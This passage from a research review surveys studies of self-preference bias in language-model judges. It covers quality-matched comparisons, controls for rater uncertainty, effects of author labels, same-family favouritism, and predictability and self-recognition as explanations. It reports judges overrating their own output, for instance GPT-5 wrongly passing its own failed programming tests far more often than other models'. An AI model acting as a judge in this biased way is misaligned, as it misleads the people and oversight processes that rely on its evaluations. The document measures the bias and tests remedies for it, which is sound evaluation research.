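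In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to control for quality by pairing answers with similar scores. They had two outside models score answers from 20 models from 0 to 10, and kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. They counted how often a rater picked its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted the rate at which it picked a designated answer from pairs written by other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked itself in 74.1% of its pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 19.3% and 42.2%, which suggests a bias against its own text.

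The matching was only approximate, since the two outside models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average. The baseline is also weaker than Yang and colleagues intended. They meant it to remove general preferences for style and length, but because either answer in an outside pair can be the designated one, it equals half the rate at which the rater makes the same choice in both orders, whatever its preferences. A rater that favors long answers and writes long answers would therefore still appear to prefer its own.

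### People as the reference

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human scores in a regression. In simplified form, it is

*rater's score = severity + slope × human score + own-text bonus + family bonus + noise*

with a further adjustment for each quality rated. The slope lets some raters spread their scores less than people do, which the simple decomposition does not allow. In their illustration, on a scale from 0 to 1, a rater has a slope of 0.8 and a bonus of 0.25. When people give two texts 0.5, that rater gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

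The full regression used nine models' ratings of 5,364 answers and summaries, each also scored by three people. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude models also favoured text from their own families. These preferences raised scores by about 0.02, enough to affect a ranking because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0.

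The method's weak point is noise in the human scores. Krippendorff's alpha among the three annotators averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Most scores were high, which lowers alpha. If human scores have a reliability of 0.5 among texts by the same model, the regression removes only about half of any quality difference between models. A model whose texts are one point better than the others' would then appear to favor itself by about half a point, and a model with worse texts would appear biased against itself.

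Human scores could also be wrong in the same direction for everyone, so Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. They removed one model family's texts and ratings from the data and used that family's average scores as the reference for everything else. The results were similar, so the annotators' mistakes are less likely to have produced the original findings.

For emotional intensity, the regression uses the readers' average as the target, so it needs enough readers per description to make that average reliable. It also assumes that the rater and the readers share all tastes unrelated to authorship. Suppose model X often writes about numbness and rates descriptions of it as more intense than readers do, whoever wrote them. The regression would attribute at least some of that difference to self-preference. To separate self-preference from this taste, the researcher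 would need to include descriptions of numbness by other models and add a term for how each rater scores numbness.

### Tasks with correct answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided disputed scores by using mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short computer programs, which all have correct answers. Each of eleven models compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents. The researchers ran each comparison with the answers in both orders and analysed the cases in which exactly one answer was correct.

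Most of the self-preference in strong models was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time, compared with 95.16% for Llama-3.3-70B. On the other two tasks, the figures for the largest Qwen and Llama models were between about 81% and 89%.

The strong models did badly when their own answers were wrong. Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its wrong answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. These percentages are high partly because the error that leads a model to write a wrong answer also leads it to judge that answer correct, whoever wrote it. A researcher who knows the right answer can tell that the rater made a mistake, but not that authorship caused the mistake.

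Chen, Wei and colleagues expect their results to extend to subjective tasks. They argue that a model's design and training cause self-preference regardless of what it is rating. They also point out that subjective texts often contain checkable parts, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay. This second reason gives little support for extending the results to a description of panic, which may contain no checkable claims.

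### Allowing for the rater's own weakness

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. For cases in which a rater's answer was worse than an opponent's, they recorded the probability that the rater would choose its own answer. They then replaced that answer with one from a third model that had also lost to the same opponent, and recorded the probability that the rater would choose the replacement. The rater faces the same difficult question both times, but has an answer of its own to favour only the first time. They measured self-preference as the difference between the two probabilities.

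On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers with a probability of 34.1%. This leaves 20.0 percentage points as possible self-preference, an estimate based on only 20 wrong answers. Llama-3.2-3B chose its own wrong answers 30.6% of the time and other models' 35.7% of the time, so it showed no sign of self-preference.

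The control also changes the interpretation of the DBG results, which had suggested that larger models were less biased. Roytburg and colleagues reused the data from that study, including the comparison between the smallest Qwen model and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The small model chose its own inferior answers with a probability of 49.8% and other models' inferior answers with a probability of 50.0%, so it was guessing. Against the same opponent, the gap between these probabilities rose with size, to 9.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and 11.9 for the 32-billion version. The two measures are compatible because the DBG score averages over all answers and larger models have fewer inferior ones, but a researcher would distrust different raters depending on which measure they used.

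In the body of their paper, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the rater's uncertainty, and only 10.4% exceeds the control. In the abstract, however, they write that 51% of earlier examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if most self-preference survived the control. Chae and colleagues cite the result as it appears in the body, attributing roughly 90% of self-preference to uncertainty.

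That average does not hold for every rater. The unweighted average of the published reductions for all tasks except news summaries is almost exactly 89.6%, but some reductions are above 100% because the rater favored other models' inferior answers more than its own. These cases offset raters that kept a substantial self-preference. For example, Qwen2.5-72B kept 19.3 of its original 62.0 points on the multiple-choice questions. The models tested are now old, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current raters.

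The control can also change conclusions about remedies. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that raters favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned in writing first. With the control, this benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

The method assumes that the replacement answer is as bad as the original, but both could lose to the same opponent even if one is slightly worse than the opponent's answer and the other is much worse. Roytburg and colleagues obtained similar results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer, or only replacements from models of similar ability. Those checks are most convincing for tasks with correct answers. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answers were inferior, so errors in their judgments also affect the control.

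A researcher could adapt the control to 1–7 ratings. For each description by model X, they would find one by another model with the same average score from readers, then check whether X rates its own description higher. This matching works at any level of quality, so it could also reveal a bonus for good descriptions, which Roytburg and colleagues left out of their test. The reader scores must be precise enough that two descriptions averaging 4.3 are equally good. Without such scores, the researcher can match only on the panel's own averages, which requires the same assumptions as the decomposition.

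## How strongly models favour their own text, with and without author labels

Two 2026 studies of recent models measured self-preference while accounting for text quality and rater severity, and reached nearly opposite results. Chae and colleagues found no self-preference on average when raters did not know whose work they were scoring, but a clear effect when the prompt described the work as the rater's own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues found that all eight of their models favoured their own unlabelled answers, and that naming the writers slightly weakened the effect.

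### Story elements from a fixed pool

To keep writing style out of the comparison, Chae and colleagues had ten models select story constraints instead of writing text. Each model received the same 200 one-sentence constraints, which described events, characters, settings or styles, and picked 20 as the most useful for a single story. It did this 30 times. Each model then rated all 300 sets three times, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence, tellability (whether the story has a point worth telling) and dimensionality (whether its elements depend on one another).

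Seven of the ten models scored their own sets higher on average than the other models' sets. The gap ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Differences in quality explain much of this, since nearly all the raters gave Kimi's sets some of their highest scores.

Adjusted for quality and severity, the average bonus models gave their own text was 0.181 points, as reported in the previous section. Excluding Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, the two raters with bunched scores, reduced it to 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to +0.06).

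Chae and colleagues also ran a check that kept all ten raters and let the bonus differ between them. The average bonus did not change, but its interval was wide (−0.08 to +0.44) because the bonuses varied between models, with a standard deviation of 0.41. If the bonuses follow a bell curve, roughly a third of such models would mark their own sets down, and about one in five would add more than half a point.

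### Medical answers ranked in groups of eight

Ansari and colleagues had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a clinical search service. Each model then saw all eight answers to a question together, without names and in random order. It scored each one from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

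The main measure, rank bias, is the average rank the other seven models gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. A value of +1 means a model ranked its own answer one position higher than the others did on average. Score bias is the same comparison using scores. The win rate is the share of competing answers that a model ranked below its own.

| Model | Rank bias (places) | Score bias (points) | Win rate | Mean rank from all eight raters |
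|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% | 1.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% | 4.39 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% | 6.99 |

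Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The three measures differ most for GPT-5.6 Terra. Its rank bias is the second largest, yet it scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other raters did. A severe rater would produce this pattern, because severity lowers all of a rater's scores without changing how it ranks the answers.

A model's win rate in its own ranking reflects the quality of its answers as well as any preference for its own text. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above nearly all its competitors', but the other models also ranked them near the top. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers below their competitors', so their win rates suggest a bias against their own text, but both ranked those answers higher than the other raters did.

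Rank bias also has weaknesses at the top and bottom of the ranking. Claude Opus 5's win rate of 99.4% means it gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.04, while the other raters gave them about 2.01. Since no rank is better than 1, its rank bias of 0.97 could hardly have been larger, however strong its preference. At the bottom, a rater that ranked answers partly at random would pull its own weak answers towards the middle, which could account for some of Qwen 3.8 27B's +0.32 without any favouritism.

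Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers, so the study cannot compare the models' rankings with expert opinion. A model may rank its own answer higher than its rivals do because the answer is better. If there is a single correct ranking, though, this can't be true of all eight models. The win rates imply that the models gave their own answers an average rank of 3.43, but the correct ranks of eight answers must average 4.5. The physicians' review is still needed to show which models are wrong and by how much.

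A second experiment used 200 simulated consultations in which each model played the doctor. Ansari and colleagues had the raters judge the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns, and average rank bias stayed between +0.53 and +0.62. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations fell from first place after two turns to last after eight, and its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. The model's rank bias stayed positive, between +0.38 and +0.62. Ansari and colleagues ran each judging condition only once, so these figures don't account for variation between runs.

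### Why the unlabelled results differ

One explanation is that medical answers contain prose and story selections do not. An answer's length, layout and way of arguing may match the rater's own habits. A list of pre-written sentences has none of these features, although it still reflects the taste of the model that chose them. Chae and colleagues showed this with a simple classifier that compared each set of sentences with the most similar other sets. It identified the model that had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. On average, however, the models did not favour their own sets.

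That is consistent with an effect of style, but the two studies also differ in other ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model in both studies, rated its own story sets 0.21 points higher than the others', a difference that could be due to chance. Its rank bias for medical answers was a modest +0.68.

The format also matters, because ranking can make a small preference look large. The average score bias across the eight models is +0.17 points, about 3% of the 0–5 scale, whereas 1.22 places in a ranking is 17% of the seven places an answer can move. Differences in how severely the models score distort the individual score biases in the table but cancel in the average, because a model's severity shifts its own bias one way and the other seven models' biases the other way by the same total.

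A small bonus could have that effect because the answers were close in quality. The models whose answers ranked second to sixth had average scores between 4.08 and 4.33, so an extra 0.17 points could lift an answer past several competitors. The raters could also rank answers in a different order from the scores they gave.

A study of emotional descriptions would resemble the medical study in its material, because the descriptions are prose, and the story study in its format, because each description receives its own score from 1 to 7. All but a few models would probably give their own descriptions a bonus of a few tenths of a point or less. If a researcher used the same scores to rank the writers, this bonus could still decide several places.

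### Self-preference under yes-or-no criteria

Specific ranking criteria neither caused nor reduced the models' preference for their own text. Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria for 100 of the questions and asked only for a ranking by overall quality. The average rank bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as before.

Pombal, Rei and Martins tested much stricter criteria in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models checked their own and one another's work against lists of yes-or-no requirements. In two of the three benchmarks, a program could check the verdicts. One contained writing instructions such as "no commas", and the other programming problems with hidden tests. For each rater, the researchers measured how often it marked failed requirements as met. They divided the rate for the rater's own work by the rate for work from unrelated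 models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On the writing instructions, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47. All but one were above 1, though only two were clearly above it. On the programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failed tests and 1.9% of those failed by unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. The ratio is this high partly because GPT-5 rarely made mistakes about other models' programs.

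A model that programs well may also make errors that are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was still between about 5 and 12. However, two programs can fail the same test because of different mistakes, so GPT-5 may partly have repeated its own misreading of a problem when it rated its program, as raters can with mathematics answers.

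The third benchmark, HealthBench, is closer to subjective rating because its criteria for medical conversations cover matters such as tone as well as accuracy. No program can check these criteria, so the majority verdict of five models served as the reference. After allowing for each rater's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, while Llama 4 Maverick showed no such bias. Conversations that tested communication increased self-preference more than most. They raised the odds of a model overrating its own work an estimated 6.5-fold, but the interval runs from 1.1 to 38.

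In the same study, self-preference on the writing instructions was markedly stronger when a rater chose between two answers than when it scored one answer or checked requirements. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison makes it easier for a rater to recognise its own answer.

### What happens when the prompt names an author

An author label is a statement in the prompt of who produced the text. To isolate its effect, Chae and colleagues paired each rater's own story sets with sets by other models that the rater had scored almost equally, using 40 pairs per rater. They presented one set at a time and described it either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Each set appeared under both labels, so the label was false for half of the ratings.

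The average score was 0.43 points higher under the "own" label, and who had really made the selection hardly mattered. The rater's own sets averaged 4.92 with the true label and 4.50 with the false one. Other models' sets averaged 4.91 when the prompt attributed them to the rater and 4.48 when it did not. The 0.43 difference is sound evidence of a label effect because it comes from scoring the same sets under both labels. That 4.92 and 4.91 are so close is not further evidence against unlabelled self-preference, because Chae and colleagues had chosen pairs with nearly equal scores.

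Dimensionality moved most, by 0.57 points, followed by originality at 0.53, tellability at 0.32 and coherence at 0.29. Comparing the labelled scores with the earlier unlabelled ones shows the direction in which each label moved them:

| Model | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
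| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten models scored a set higher when the prompt called it their own than when it called it another model's. Compared with no label, six raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Scores from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed reliably only under the "own" label, and those from GPT-5.5 only under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B responded most strongly to the labels, but it had also marked down its own unlabelled sets the most, so a test without labels would not have revealed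 how strongly it reacts to them.

On average, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28, so even truthful labels would change a panel's results. If ten models rated their own and one another's texts, nine raters would see "another language model" on any given text, and the panel mean would fall by about 0.24. The order of the texts might hardly change, but a researcher could not compare their scores with those from an unlabelled study.

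Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals written by the same ten models. Another model first rewrote all the proposals in a common style. The raters then used scales from 1 to 10 to score 85 pairs of proposals that had received similar scores without labels. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. Relative to the length of the scale, the overall effect was about a third as large as for story selections.

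However, the models rated a proposal 0.12 points less feasible when the prompt called it their own, and their ratings of expected effectiveness showed no clear change. The label therefore does not simply make a rater more generous. A rater that finds an idea more novel might also judge it harder to carry out, although Chae and colleagues did not test this. Because the effect differs between criteria, a researcher cannot predict its direction for emotional descriptions, where an "own" label could raise ratings of vividness and lower ratings of intensity.

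### "Your own" and a model's name are different labels

Ansari and colleagues also tested labels, with a different result. For 200 of their questions, they showed which model wrote each answer. Average rank bias fell by about 8%, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Seven of the eight models showed less self-preference with names, but only the change for Claude Opus 5 was clear when the models were considered individually.

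Unlike the label "your own selection", a model's name carries a reputation, which can be good or bad. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 short blog posts, ten by each model. The name "Claude" raised a post's results and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written it. Gemini chose its own post as the best of three 45.3% of the time without labels, but only 11.3% of the time with true labels. When the researchers labelled Gemini's posts as Claude's, Gemini chose them 51.4% of the time. The study is small, but shifts this large are unlikely to be noise alone.

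False author names changed the share of "best" votes by up to 50 percentage points, but changed quality ratings by no more than 12 points on a 100-point scale. As with the medical rankings, a modest change in how good a text seems can reverse a choice between similar texts.

Reputation also explains how names could strongly affect rankings and still leave rank bias almost unchanged. If the name "Claude" lifts an answer by one place in every rater's ranking, including Claude's own, the gap between the writer's rank and the others' rank stays the same. The small change in favouritism that Ansari and colleagues measured therefore does not show that the raters ignored the names. Some models also had little room to rank their own answers higher. Claude Opus 5, for example, already ranked its own answer first in almost every unlabelled case.

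An author label identifies a text as the rater's own only if the rater has correct information about its own name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that some models lacked this information when used through a programming interface, as they usually are in panel studies. Asked which version of Claude they were, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0. On ChatGPT's public website, where hidden instructions include the model's name, GPT-4o matched "GPT" with positive words and its rivals' names with negative ones at least 90% of the time. Through the programming interface, it did so about half the time, as expected by chance.

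A one-line instruction stating the model's name restored the preference, and a false name shifted it to the rival. The effect also appeared in ratings on a 7-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave 5.17 to a job candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12, respectively. Current models may have more reliable information about their names, but a study that uses names as labels should still ask each rater which model it is.

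The wording "your own" avoids both complications, though it does not always change scores. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model it had produced something did not by itself make its ratings more favourable, but placing the material in the model's own earlier turn in the conversation did. Most of the tasks involved code and computer use, where a rater has more facts to go on than it does with story ideas.

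### Hiding authors and excluding a model's own scores

Hiding the author takes no extra work and removes the 0.43-point label effect. It does not remove preferences triggered by the text itself, which accounted for most or all of the self-preference in the medical study. A panel study should leave out any statement about authorship, even a uniform one such as "this was written by an AI", because it could shift the scores overall. Each rating should also start in a new conversation, so that a model never scores a text it wrote earlier in the same exchange.

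Another remedy is to discard every score that a model gives its own text. This removes self-preference in the strict sense, but it means that a different group of raters scores each writer. The made-up example from the previous section, in which rater Y was too lenient, rater Z was too harsh and all three models had the same bonus, shows the effect:

| | X's texts | Y's texts | Z's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
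| True quality | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Mean of all three raters | 5.10 | 4.10 | 3.10 |
| Own scores excluded | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| Severity removed, then own scores excluded | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Excluding each rater's scores for its own texts makes the comparison worse here. It removes the lenient rater from Y's texts and the harsh one from Z's, so the gap between Y and Z shrinks from 1.00 to 0.50. The full panel preserves the gaps because all three bonuses are equal. Unequal bonuses would distort them, but only by a fraction of each bonus, since only one of the three raters adds it. The safe order is to estimate each rater's severity from its scores for other models' texts, subtract it, and only then exclude those it gave its own texts.

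Excluding models' scores for their own text also leaves in place any favouritism between related models. No model judged its own text in *Who Judges Matters*, yet a text got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in its writer's family than from the other judges. In 18.5% of comparisons, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two writers reached a different result from a panel that represented four families equally. Favouritism may not explain all of those differences, because the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the two texts swapped places. A study that excludes models' scores for their own text should also report its results without scores from the writer's whole family.

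### Voting and rewriting

A majority vote can reduce self-preference without excluding any model. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five models from different families. For GPT-5's programs, the ratio fell from about 20 when GPT-5 judged alone to 4.2 for the vote, still far from 1. The vote lowered the ratio for four of the five models on the programming problems but made no clear difference on the writing instructions. Letting raters reason more did not reduce self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio on the writing instructions rose from 0.98 by default to about 1.6 at each of three reasoning settings, although its verdicts became more accurate.

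A panel used to measure a model's bias can also understate that bias if it includes the model itself. When Pombal and colleagues removed each rater's model family from the reference vote on HealthBench, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, and the ratio for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120B rose from 1.00, which indicates no self-preference, to 1.26.

The remaining option is to change the text so that a rater cannot recognise its own style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about long passages, using cases in which the rater's own answer was wrong and another model's was right. Replacing two words in the rater's answer with synonyms made the rater choose that answer less often. Human readers judged the original and altered versions equal in quality, and the raters reacted less to the same kind of change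 in other models' answers, so worse wording does not seem to explain the effect.

A more thorough rewrite had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng had each rater paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers were in the rater's own style. The rater chose its own wrong answer more often than it had before the paraphrase. They conclude that once style no longer separates two answers, a rater favours the one whose content it agrees with. That preference could not be removed without also removing the rater's judgement about which answer is right.

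Rewriting causes another problem when the texts describe feelings. Replacing two words with synonyms rarely changes whether an answer about a passage is correct, but a description's intensity depends on its wording. If a researcher replaces "numb" with "dazed" in D2, the panel is rating a different experience. Before using such rewrites, the researcher would need human readers to confirm that the original and altered descriptions are equally intense.

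## Why text that resembles a model's own output can score higher

A panel study that discards every score a model gives its own text can still favour text that resembles that model's writing. For example, if model A rates descriptions written by a smaller version of itself, it may add a few tenths of a point because the two models write similarly.

Researchers have proposed four reasons why a model may give higher scores to text that resembles its own output. The text may be easy for the rater to predict. It may share the rater's surface style, such as its sentence rhythm and layout. The writer may have learned from the same data as the rater, or from the rater's output. Or the rater may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it wrote the text itself. These explanations overlap, because a model that learns from the rater's output also picks up the rater's style and produces text that the rater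 can predict more easily.

### Measuring how predictable a text is

The probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words also show how predictable it finds a text. The log-probability of a word is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is zero for a certain word and further below zero for a more surprising one. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) Suppose a model gives the four words of "I couldn't feel anything" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Then

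*mean log-probability = (ln 0.1 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.4) / 4 = −1.38*

*perplexity = exp(1.38) = 4.0*

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if there were four equally likely options. More predictable text has a lower perplexity.

Short texts can look less predictable than they are. In Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, a story consisting only of the word "Silence" had a perplexity of about 490, because the model had no context for it. The researchers solved this by placing the writing prompt before each story and averaging over the story's words only. A study of one- or two-sentence descriptions would need the same correction.

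### The familiarity account

The idea that raters favour predictable text comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024). The paper used 33,000 conversations in which people had chosen between two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's. This 52-point gap probably overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, and some of the few votes against it may have been noise.

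To find the cause, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Four of six small models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Their preference was about equally strong whether or not one of the answers was their own, which suggests that authorship mattered only because a model's own text is easier for it to predict. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test this explanation on the model with the largest bias.

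Later evidence suggests that predictability is only part of the cause. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a model compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between an answer's relative perplexity and the model's preference for it. At the same difference in perplexity, the model was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English. Pombal and colleagues looked at the quarter of outputs most predictable to each rater, where self-preference should have disappeared if predictability fully explained it. On programming problems, raters still passed their own failed tests 1.48 times as often as other models' failed tests, but the ratio was 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for writing instructions.

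### The recognition account

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then tried to pick out their own summaries from pairs. GPT-4 succeeded 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference, so the training procedure probably did not create it.

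Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal link as initial, and they did not control for the quality of the summaries. Recognition was also much weaker when a model saw one summary at a time, as it would on a panel that scores from 1 to 7. In that setting, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any useful degree, and it rarely identified any summary as its own. Two later studies, reviewed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

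In some tasks, though, models favour their own outputs more when they recognise them. Pombal and colleagues asked nine models whether they had written each output. On programming problems, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that the raters recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. The difference was much smaller for writing instructions (1.16 and 1.09). Recognition may not be the cause, since a rater might identify a program as its own because it looks correct and then pass it for the same reason.

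Mahbub and Feng tried to separate the effect of a familiar style from that of agreement about the answer. They took multiple-choice questions that the rater had answered wrongly and another model had answered correctly, then swapped the explanations so that the rater's own explanation supported the other model's answer. The three strongest of the five models became more likely to choose that answer even though it contradicted their own, so for these models a familiar style could outweigh agreement about the answer.

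Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as the explanation. They expected each model to find its own selection of story elements the most familiar, but on average the models did not favour their own selections. This argument assumes that a model finds the sentences it selects easy to predict, which may not be true of sentences it did not write. Their stronger objection is that an author label can change the score of an unchanged text, which predictability cannot explain. But a label may affect scores in a different way from the text itself. Familiarity and recognition may also be compatible explanations, since a model could use predictability to recognise its own text.

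### Favouring models from the same family

A model can favour text from its own family even when it never rates its own output. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni and colleagues tested four families of models with downloadable weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A rater from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. None of the 9,312 judgements involved a rater's own text. An answer that won in both orders counted as a full win, and one that won in only one order counted as a tie.

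| Family | Support from its own family's rater | Average support from the other raters | Same-family lift | Naive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The last two columns are in percentage points, and small discrepancies are due to rounding. The naive difference is a rater's support for its own family minus its average support for the other three. Like the simplest measure of self-preference, it reflects both bias and answer quality. Qwen wrote the strongest answers, so its rater's support for them was partly deserved. Across the four families, the naive difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers.

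The same-family lift compares different raters on the same family's answers. Like the decomposition of self-preference, this removes the effect of quality. The lift was positive for all four families, and Yi was as biased as Qwen. It averaged 6.7 points, but only 3.7 without the Qwen rater, so its size depends heavily on which models are on the panel.

Position bias may have hidden part of the effect, because many pairs counted as ties when their winner changed with the order of the texts. Among the remaining pairs, the lift was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues do not treat that figure as a corrected estimate, because these pairs were a different mix of texts and raters.

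Text from a rater's own model family was far more predictable to it than text from other families, with a mean log-probability of −0.69 compared with −1.38 (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Awuni and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for quality, length and broad similarity of style, and found that being from the same family raised an answer's odds of winning by 35% (a coefficient of 0.299). When they added predictability to the regression, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, equivalent to a 12% increase in the odds.

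That reduction does not mean that predictability causes 61% of family preference. Shared training data could make a text both easier for the rater to predict and more likely to score highly, even if predictability itself has no effect on the score. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can also change the other coefficients without any causal link. And a text may be predictable to a rater because it is well written. Awuni and colleagues checked quality against two people's judgements on a subset of the answers, and the family effect did not shrink, but the two people agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48).

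Not every rater favours models related to it. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same kind of comparison across raters of story feedback. The Gemma rater favoured its smaller relative by 3.8 points and the Llama rater by 2.6, while the Qwen rater marked its relative down by 2.8.

Pombal and colleagues describe a family effect in medical conversations, where their two larger Gemma models overrated the small Gemma 3 4B by 3.1 and 4.4 points on a 100-point scale. But two unrelated Qwen models overrated it by 4.1 and 4.9 points, so weaker raters in general seem to have overrated this model.

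### Separating predictability from quality

Awuni and colleagues suggest a direct test by varying a text's predictability while keeping its quality fixed. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build such texts and found it difficult. Raising the randomness of a model's word choices made its stories much less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In a blind reading of four pairs, the ordinary stories all scored 5 out of 5 for coherence, while the more random ones scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. Asking the model for an improbable story hardly changed predictability. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and two of the four less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic. A rater might prefer the predictable stories in these pairs because they are better.

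Nik Khah and Bahreini's main experiment tested whether training makes models prefer predictable writing. A base model has only learned to continue text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The experiment used models from each of these stages in two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Models from every stage wrote short stories and compared pairs of stories by the other family.

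Training made the models' writing more predictable but hardly changed them as raters. Measured with a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than their base model's, and the trained Zephyr models' stories were 24% to 25% less surprising. When the researchers asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. Ten prompts are too few to rule out a small increase, and the upper limit was about 5 points for pairs with the largest differences in predictability.

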